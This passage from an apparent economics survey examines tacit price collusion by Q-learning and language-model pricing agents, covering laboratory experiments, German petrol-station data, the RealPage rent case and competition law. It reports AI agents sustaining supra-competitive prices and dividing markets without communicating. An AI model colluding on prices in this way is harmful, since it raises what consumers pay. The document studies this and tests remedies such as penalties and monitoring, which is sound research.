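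| 0 | 1.85 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 1 | None is high enough |

Exploration disrupts cooperation more than it disrupts defection, because each random undercut sets off a punishment among cooperating sellers, whereas a seller that always defects doesn't react to it. Above an exploration rate of about 16 percent, even the most patient sellers should spend most of their time defecting. The threshold also depends on the size of the payoffs, which Chwe's theory leaves out.

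Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million periods for each. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The boundary scored about 0.91 to 0.92 at predicting whether cooperative strategies would dominate. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both sellers would charge low prices more than half the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both would charge high prices that often. Near the boundary, the sellers often charge different prices and take turns being undercut, so the boundary is better at predicting when defection stops dominating than when full collusion takes over.

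The tests covered discount factors only up to 0.85, so the gaps for 0.95 in the table are an extrapolation. Predictions were worse for agents that learn and explore slowly, because they may need more than 200 million periods to reach their long-run behavior. At one price per minute, that would take about 380 years, so firms might replace many real agents before they get near the predicted shares.

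The share of time that agents spend colluding is a useful measure of harm to consumers, but it doesn't measure how long each spell of collusion lasts. If prices are high 60 percent of the time, there could have been a few very long spells or thousands of short ones. One would need to know the length of the spells to tell how easily a collusive arrangement breaks down.

### Why lasting collusion is weak evidence of foresight

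The agents that could not see their rivals kept their prices high for a million rounds, even though undercutting would have provoked no reaction for them to foresee. Even the Q-learners that do retaliate learned to do so from experience. Therefore, neither durable collusion nor a price war followed by recovery is evidence that agents are farsighted.

A better test would change the consequences of undercutting and observe what an agent does before it experiences the new ones. In the two-seller dilemma with a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting is profitable if the rival needs more than 27 periods to respond. Suppose the sellers are told that all responses will now take 30 periods. A farsighted seller would undercut immediately, but a Q-learner cannot use the announcement and would keep its price high until it found through its own experiments that undercutting had become profitable.

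## Experiments with language models as pricing agents

Market experiments with language models vary what the agents know, how patient they are and whom they face, and some record what happens after one seller undercuts another. So far they don't test how agents respond to an announced change in how their rivals react.

Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in the market from Calvano and colleagues' simulations, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents set prices for 300 periods in each of 42 runs. Before each decision, an agent saw the last 100 periods and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period.

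Half of the runs used a "profit prompt", which told the agents to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other half used a "sales prompt", which allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit index was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the profit prompt also answered that undercutting sells more. The wording therefore seems to have changed the agents' focus rather than their knowledge. In auctions, a similar change of emphasis raised the bidders' average profit from 0.6 to 11.5 percent of the item's value.

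In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt test with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit index was 0.43, so the newer model still charged too much but earned less from it.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by adding to the sales prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. If the fear of future losses kept prices up, this should have lowered them, but the average stayed at 1.69. The instruction gave no discount rate, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before. They speculate that just mentioning the future made the agents consider it more.

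### Expected and actual retaliation

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Of these, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and most of them come from agents with the profit prompt.

To find out whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting, deleted its insights, and let it choose its price again. On average, the price rose by 0.039 with sentences about avoiding price wars and fell by 0.038 with sentences about undercutting. The difference between these results is about 17 percent of the gap between the competitive and the monopoly price. Deleting the insights can't explain it, because they were deleted in both cases.

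This is better evidence than the written plans alone because it shows that the text influences the price. It is weaker evidence that the agents feared retaliation, since all three sentences about price wars also included advice against cutting prices, and an agent could follow that advice without considering how its rival would respond. A better test would use a prediction of a price war that includes no advice.

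To examine whether agents would actually retaliate, Fish and colleagues estimated how strongly an agent's price follows its own and its rival's price from the previous period. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and estimated the same relationships. The prompts had the same effect, though prices were lower. The table applies both sets of estimates to agents with the profit prompt whose rival cuts its price by 0.10.

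| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut in the next period | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Eventual price cut if the rival's price stays low | 0.020 | 0.095 |

For comparison, a seller that always made the most profitable reply to its rival's current price would lower its own price by about 0.04. Fish and colleagues consider their estimates consistent with reward and punishment, but the GPT-4 agents' average response was smaller than that seller's.

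Suppose two GPT-4 agents charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.61. Its rival would eventually come down by only about 0.04, and the undercutter would earn about 6 percent more than before. If two DeepSeek agents charge 1.73 and one cuts its price to 1.58, the rival would slowly follow almost all the way. With a discount factor of 0.95, the undercutter would lose between 5 and 6 percent. On these averages, retaliation would deter undercutting among the DeepSeek agents but not among the GPT-4 agents, which nevertheless charged more. (These figures combine the published estimates with the market's demand formula and are not published results.)

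The estimates come from ordinary price movements, so they may understate how strongly the agents would react to a large cut. The DeepSeek agents' prices also barely moved after settling, which makes their eventual response uncertain. Still, the GPT-4 agents may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have started. This resembles the caution behind Chwe's largest consistent set, where a possible reaction is enough to deter a move.

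### Patience, data and the number of sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Most of their agents used an open DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a factor of 0. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, but a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

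| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents with unequal data | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
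| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

The pairs with a Q-learner and the groups of five never met the condition for ending early, and their figures are averages of the lowest price in the last period. The other runs stopped soon after prices settled, so they can't show how long the collusion would have lasted.

In a repeated game, a myopic seller undercuts its rival regardless of the later consequences. Pairing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the price, though not to the competitive level. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. These prices don't require any threat of retaliation. If a seller expects its rival to respond to any price with the most profitable reply, its best price under the demand formula is about 1.65. The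 patient agent may therefore have looked exactly one reply ahead. But its profit would have been nearly the same at any price between 1.60 and 1.70, so the match could be a coincidence.

In the condition with unequal data, one agent saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own results. The less informed agent kept its price at 1.60 in the detailed run. Its rival tried a higher price, got no response, and then settled at 1.55. Chwe assumes that everyone sees a move before responding to it, but here the less informed agent could not see the undercutting and did not respond.

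A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took 458 periods on average to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader because its price was steadier and the smaller model's price gradually moved towards it. In one run, once the smaller model was keeping its price between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one undercut it by going down to 1.75. The smaller model stayed at about 1.80 and earned about 13 percent less than the larger one.

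The percentages for three or more sellers understate the collusion because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. As sellers join, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The next table shows both prices, recalculated from the demand formula. The last column shows where the observed price lies between them, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

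| Patient agents | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Above competitive price | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three agents therefore reached the monopoly price of 2.00 exactly, although the round number may have helped them coordinate. Collusion weakened with a fourth and a fifth seller, but even the lowest price among five agents was well above the competitive level.

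Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, so far above the monopoly price that their profit index was only about 0.14. With one patient and one myopic agent, the average price fell to 2.00 and the index rose to about 0.96, assuming both charged the same price. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, barely more than cost, although either would have immediately earned more by raising its price. The agents seem to have exaggerated their instructions to be patient or myopic rather than worked out what would be profitable.

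### Four models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models they used. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each with as little reasoning as its provider allowed. Each combination had 20 runs, all of which lasted the full 200 periods.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
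|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's index was negative because in most runs its prices drifted far above the monopoly price of 2.05 and drove customers away, not because it competed. Two GPT agents were also enough to keep most markets from settling. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market.

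Final prices depended heavily on starting prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, the price stayed at 3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Yet by the demand formula, an agent that cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 16 times as much in that period. The price lasted because none of the four agents tried such a cut, much as Q-learners that stop exploring can fail to discover profitable price cuts.

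Lee also counted how often an agent lowered its price right after a rival had newly undercut it:

| Model | Periods 2 to 30 | Periods 31 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% |

Most late undercuts therefore went unanswered in the next period. Sellers that undercut slightly could keep the extra profit. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The profit index was 0.59 for the Gemini agents and 0.87 for the DeepSeek agents. In pairings of two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. (In the market with one of each, Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek.)

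Lee compares this pattern to the price-leadership model, where outsiders earn more than cartel members. In the five-firm cartel example, foresight alone could not determine who would be the outsider, but in these markets the models' pricing habits did. Gemini started with a high price and stopped lowering it early, which let DeepSeek charge a little less. This pattern doesn't require foresight, and the prompt didn't ask the agents to consider their rivals' responses.

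### Undercutting that rivals tolerate

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies a harsher market, in which the lowest price wins all the customers. It compares agents that use the full price history to choose a price every period with agents that work from summaries. In one version, the summary agents see only their own results and choose probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods. Two full-history agents kept prices high and left consumers 15 percent of the total surplus. When two of these summary agents competed, they moved towards the competitive price and consumers received 95 percent.

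To isolate the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the gap between the observed price and the competitive price. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. An agent's ability to observe and recall its rival's moves therefore matters a good deal, as Chwe's assumption of public moves would suggest. Nearly all of the agents' written plans discussed the rival when agents saw its prices and had the full history, but very few did when the prices were hidden and the history was summarized.

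Bichler and colleagues also paired a full-history agent with a summary agent that chose probabilities every period. Both used Gemini 3 Flash and saw each other's prices. In the last 100 of 300 periods, the full-history agent always charged 0.36, the highest price allowed. The summary agent matched this price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, which won it the whole market in those periods. It therefore earned about two thirds of the profit, and the full-history agent never retaliated.

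Tolerating the undercuts may have been reasonable, since a third of nearly the full monopoly profit is more than half of the small profit left in a price war. The remaining members of the five-firm cartel tolerate an outsider for a similar reason. But the full-history agent might have earned half of the near-monopoly profit by punishing each undercut briefly, and the run doesn't show whether it considered this.

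When Bichler and colleagues hid the full-history agent's price from its rival, the high price became less stable but did not disappear, as with Arslan and colleagues' Q-learners. The full-history agent kept returning to a high price and sometimes cut it to win back customers. The rival learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable and set its own price somewhat below the full-history agent's, which earned it 71 percent of the profit. The average price customers paid fell from 0.356 to 0.26. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest" and don't claim it is an equilibrium.

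In another run, a full-history agent faced a standard learning program that used its rival's observed prices and kept its own price one or two steps below the agent's. The language model kept its price high for about 200 periods, after which both prices fell to about 0.19. In the two-seller dilemma, such a slow reaction would deter undercutting only if the discount factor were above 0.993.

More reasoning did not make high prices more stable in the few runs that tested it. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from 2026, a full-history agent and a summary agent without reasoning charged the maximum in almost every period and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price stayed high, but the full-history agent took 96 percent of the profit. Two full-history agents with medium reasoning alternated between undercutting and restoring a high price. An agent that reasons more may notice not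 only that its rival might retaliate, but also that it tolerates undercutting. Each of these results comes from a single run, and none of the market experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Do copies of one model amount to a joint move?

Chwe's theory predicts lasting efficient collusion most clearly when sellers can move together. Agents that share a model might do this without communicating, because they act alike in the same situation.

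The two-seller dilemma shows how alike they would have to be. Suppose both prices are low. A seller that raises its price gives up one unit of profit but gains four if the other seller raises its price as well. If the two decide independently, each attempt costs one unit on average. An attempt pays for itself in the same period only if the rival is over 25 percentage points more likely to raise its price when the seller does than when it doesn't. (This threshold is an inference from the payoffs, and the experiments do not measure the correlation.)

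Identical opening prices are the best evidence for such coordination. Four Gemini agents all opened at 3.00 without any contact, which was in effect a shared decision, but DeepSeek agents opened at different prices. After the first period, even copies of the same model receive different inputs because each has its own notes, and random sampling can also lead them to different prices.

It is harder for agents to leave a low price together than to start at a high one, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. In half of Lee's all-DeepSeek runs, the agents undercut each other by a cent at a time and were still near the competitive price when the run ended, even though they were copies of the same model. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, three full-history agents repeatedly fell into price wars and recovered. The lowest price can recover only once every low-priced seller has raised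 its price, though they need not do so in the same period. Four such agents also escaped early price wars and all charged the maximum from period 74 on.

Copies are therefore at best an unreliable substitute for joint moves. They may also act alike without expecting to gain, whereas Chwe's coalitions move when all their members expect to gain. Fish and colleagues did not tell their agents that the rival used the same model, so the agents had no stated reason to expect a matching move. Agents that could communicate would come closer to Chwe's coalitions. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

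If shared habits do sustain an arrangement, replacing one copy of the model could end it. The experiments compare different combinations of models but don't replace a model partway through a run. Keppo and colleagues come closest by pairing a language model with a Q-learner that had already settled with another Q-learner. The new pair did not settle within 1,000 periods, and when the Q-learner no longer learned, the lowest price ended only slightly above the competitive level. This suggests that responses learned with one partner may not work with another, but it doesn't show what would happen if a firm only upgraded its language model.

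### Market division and tested remedies

Sellers can also collude by dividing up products instead of raising prices on the same one. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two language-model firms chose how much to produce of two goods, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply. The cost difference may have made this easier than agreeing on a price, since it gave the firms a way to decide who should take which good. In Chwe's theory, that choice depends on the firms' expectations.

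*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares two remedies for collusion in this kind of market, with 90 runs for each condition. The first was a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompt. The second was a set of public rules with penalties. A separate program enforced these rules based on market outcomes, without directly changing the agents' decisions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without a remedy and in 5.6 percent with enforced penalties. The ban alone brought no reliable improvement.

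The experiment included pairs of sellers using the same model and pairs using models from different providers. According to Lee's summary, both kinds of pairs colluded to a similar degree, so using the same model gave the sellers no clear advantage in dividing the market.

Garra tested a warning, a penalty and a third seller in the pricing market, with seven runs per condition. The index here measures prices rather than profits, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

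| Remedy | Index, profit prompt | Index, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty that grows with past overcharges | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Penalties worked better than prompts in both of these studies, but Keppo and colleagues found that a prompt could lower prices sharply. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents charged 1.04 instead of 2.31. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also included GPT-5 mini among their models, so the choice of model may not be the main reason for the disagreement. The markets and the wording of the bans differed too.

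A penalty changes the payoffs, which in Chwe's theory creates a new game that may have other stable outcomes. Foresight would help agents adapt, but Garra's result doesn't depend on it. The agents did not know the penalty formula and saw only their reduced profits. Garra also found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognized the penalty. They may simply have learned from experience that high prices were no longer profitable, as a Q-learner would.

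The third seller provides the most direct evidence on entry. It chose random prices around 1.47 and took part in every period, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a newcomer disrupts an established arrangement. With the profit prompt, the language models charged 1.33 on average, below the competitive benchmark of 1.38 for this market. They could have earned more by colluding with each other. If the third seller had always charged 1.47, the demand formula implies that the two models would have earned the most together at about 1.56, and about a fifth less at 1.33. The two models failed to sustain a high price alongside an outsider, which farsighted cartel members can do in the five-firm example.

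## Evidence from deployed pricing systems

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, every station has had to report each price change to a public authority in real time, so rivals can see almost every move, as Chwe's theory assumes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study software that became widely available in 2017. Its developers say it learns from past prices and sales, and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

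No public record shows which stations bought the software, so in the working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures occurred within four weeks of each other. This identified 3,323 stations, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017.

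Stations that adopted the software were in denser areas and had more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations could be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office may subsidize the software for all its stations, regardless of local conditions. The method fails if brands that promoted the software also raised their prices for some other reason.

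The table shows the working paper's results for postcodes with exactly two stations, compared with similar markets where neither adopted. The average margin there was 8.4 cents per litre. (The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.)

| Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95 percent interval | Change in the chance of answering a price cut with a cut within five minutes |
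|---|---|---|---|
| One station | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 | No clear change |
| Both stations | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 | +18 percentage points |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | +6 points |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 | +8 points |
| Both, after a year | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 | +23 points |

Margins rose by about 38 percent when both stations adopted, and did not clearly change when only one did. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, summarize the final version of the study in an article of the same name. The final version used four pricing habits instead of three to identify adopters, and classified about 20 percent of stations as such. Margins rose by almost 40 percent in markets with two or three stations when all of them adopted.

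The result rests on few markets. Both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes in the working paper. Stations without a local competitor showed no significant change in average margin, which Assad and colleagues take as evidence that the software affected competition rather than, say, demand forecasting. But the estimate for these stations is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for stations with competitors.

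The order of events is consistent with the software having learned to deter undercutting. Stations began to match price cuts more often in the first six months, before margins had clearly risen, but did not become more likely to match price increases. A seller that responded faster to every change would have matched both more often. Undercutting also seems to have become rarer, but the size of the estimated fall is not reliable. The estimate is 13 percentage points, yet undercutting happened on only 10 percent of days in markets without adopters.

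The delay of about a year is harder to interpret. Assad and colleagues compare it with the long training that Calvano and colleagues' agents needed. But a station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year, whereas the simulated agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods. The software may have trained on older data or learned from periods when it kept the price the same. Human cartels can also be slow to raise prices, and Assad and colleagues cite vitamin cartels that took several years.

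Faster reactions probably don't explain the increase by themselves. Among stations whose response time changed abruptly, the average fell from 64 to 54 minutes. In the two-seller dilemma, either delay would be short enough to deter a patient seller. More reliable reactions may have mattered more. (This is an inference from the repeated-game calculation, not a finding of the study.)

The records end in December 2018, about a year and a half after most stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Margins were still rising then, so the records can't show how long the high margins lasted or what would have ended them.

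### Online sellers and the advantage of being slow

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) reports that online medicine sellers with faster pricing technology respond quickly when slower rivals change their prices. The claim that this technology raised prices comes from the paper's model, in which a firm's software commits it for a while to a rule for responding to its rivals. The observations alone don't establish that claim.

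The model's logic resembles that of the patient language model that charged about 1.65 against a myopic rival. Suppose one seller in that market can change its price only once a week, while its rival's software always makes the most profitable reply. The slow seller again does best at about 1.65, and the fast one replies with about 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive level, although neither seller punishes the other. (These figures come from the demand formula and are not in the study.)

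An agent that reprices faster than its rival can commit to a response, which Chwe's players cannot do. High prices sustained by this commitment last as long as the speed difference, whether or not the faster agent looks ahead. Assad and colleagues tested one implication of this mechanism in Germany. They found no significant change in a station's margin when only its rival adopted the software, so the mechanism does not seem to explain the German result.

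### RealPage and the shared supplier

The best-known rent-setting software comes from RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The complaint alleges that landlords unlawfully agreed to share this data and to use software designed to align their rents.

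Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data when its software calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. Any nonpublic data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a separate case brought by renters, a Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The District of Columbia's suit is still open, but a judge has vacated the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

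None of these settlements establishes that the software raised rents. The parties reached the federal settlement without a trial, and Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the renters' settlements, states that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The economic evidence is mixed. In 2024, Calder-Wang and Kim found that pricing software had both anticompetitive and procompetitive effects in apartment rentals.

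Even if the allegations are true, the case is a poor test of whether independent agents can reach an understanding. If a supplier recommends a high price to both sellers in the dilemma and both accept, they go directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. This is close to a joint move, which independent agents have no obvious way to make. Lawyers call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion, with the supplier as the hub.

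The temptation to undercut remains, since each landlord can still reject the supplier's recommendation. But a supplier with access to signed leases can detect discounts that advertised rents don't reveal, and its software can adjust the other landlords' rents even if none of them notices the discount or plans a response. Whether such an arrangement lasts may therefore depend more on the supplier's contracts and data than on the landlords' foresight.

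*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that predictions can also be correlated because firms trained on similar data or built on similar pretrained models. Two shops that use the same language model share a supplier in this weaker sense, even if the supplier never passes data between them.

A shared software supplier may also have contributed to the German result. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations there used software from one company, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues could not observe whether two competing stations used the same software, so they can't separate independent learning from the effects of a common program.

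### Parallel pricing and the law

This distinction also matters legally. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires some form of agreement, and courts don't treat parallel prices as illegal just because each firm knowingly follows the others. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", but it leaves firms free to adapt independently to what their rivals do. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law, even if tacit collusion follows.

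California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone to adopt its recommended price. New York's law concerns software that coordinates rents among landlords. Neither law appears to cover a single firm's agent that only responds to rivals' public prices.

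*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law can't solve the problem, because algorithms can harm consumers without collusion. It instead proposes regulating when and how firms set prices.

### Language models with real prices

Much less is known about pricing by language models. Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta's use of generative AI for some domestic fares. They consider such uses too recent to have produced public data at scale. A single shop can't show how two sellers' agents would respond to each other, and researchers can't tell from Delta's fares alone which ones a model set or what it predicted competitors would do.

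Some deployed agents may not set the final price. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares a price change and a human operator approves it. The operator's patience and foresight then matter too, as does the time approval takes.

### Changes that could end high prices

When a firm updates its model, the new agent may not have learned to respond to rivals as the old one had. Laboratory agents often lost profit when they met an unfamiliar partner, but there is no comparable field study of model updates. If the German software really needed a year to learn, an update that erased this learning could restore competition for months. However, a shared supplier might update all the sellers' agents at once, and the agents could then change their prices together.

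The evidence on prompts also comes only from the laboratory, where small changes in wording moved prices considerably. Firms rarely publish their prompts. Bichler and colleagues add that auditing the prompt and the model would not be enough, because prices also depend on how the firm presents past prices to the agent and how often it asks for a new price.

Legal documents address staff who override prices, but the effect of overrides on the durability of collusion has not been measured. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the RealPage case, would bar it from using outside software that rewards it for accepting recommended rents or that has a built-in price floor. These terms make sense if independent decisions by staff can undermine aligned rents. But staff could also stabilize collusion, for example by ending a price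 war that the software would have continued.

The German working paper provides some field evidence on entry. A station's margin is about 0.2 cents lower for each additional competitor in its postcode, whereas margins rise by 0.8 cents after adoption. Entry is not random, so the 0.2 cent difference may not be the effect of entry. The estimate also covers all stations, and doesn't show whether two stations with high margins would fight a newcomer, include it or tolerate it. Assad and colleagues checked that their results hold without the markets where stations opened or closed, which rules out one source of error but doesn't show how collusion survives entry.

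The evidence on demand shocks covers how pricing software reacts to them. The final German study treated stronger responses to oil prices and local weather as signs that a seller had adopted the software. Whether these reactions make collusion more or less durable is still a matter of argument. Better forecasts could help sellers detect undercutting, but could also help them choose the best moment to undercut. Assad and colleagues cite theoretical work in which better predictions make collusion possible in some markets and break it in others.

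### What prices can't reveal about foresight

Suppose price records show that two stations keep high margins, rarely undercut each other and match every cut within five minutes. Several kinds of seller could produce these records:

- Both sellers work out in advance that a cut would provoke a reaction and leave them worse off.
- Both use software that has learned from earlier cuts that undercutting doesn't pay.
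- One has a fixed policy of matching lower prices, as Shell introduced in Germany in 2015, and the other has got used to it.
- One supplier's program sets both prices.

Only the first requires foresight. More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because Chwe's theory depends on what players expect would happen after moves they don't make. Researchers also see fewer price cuts when deterrence works better. When a seller does cut its price, the data show how its rival responded, but not whether the seller expected that response.

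An announced change in reaction times could separate farsighted agents from Q-learners in a simulation, but the results would be harder to interpret in a real market. If a regulator announced that stations could change their prices only once a month from a future date, employees could also read the announcement and change the agent's settings. An immediate price cut might then reflect the employees' foresight instead of the agent's.

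An authority would need access to the agent itself to study it. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging those that punish price cuts. An authority could also announce slower reactions during such a test, when no employee can change the agent's settings.
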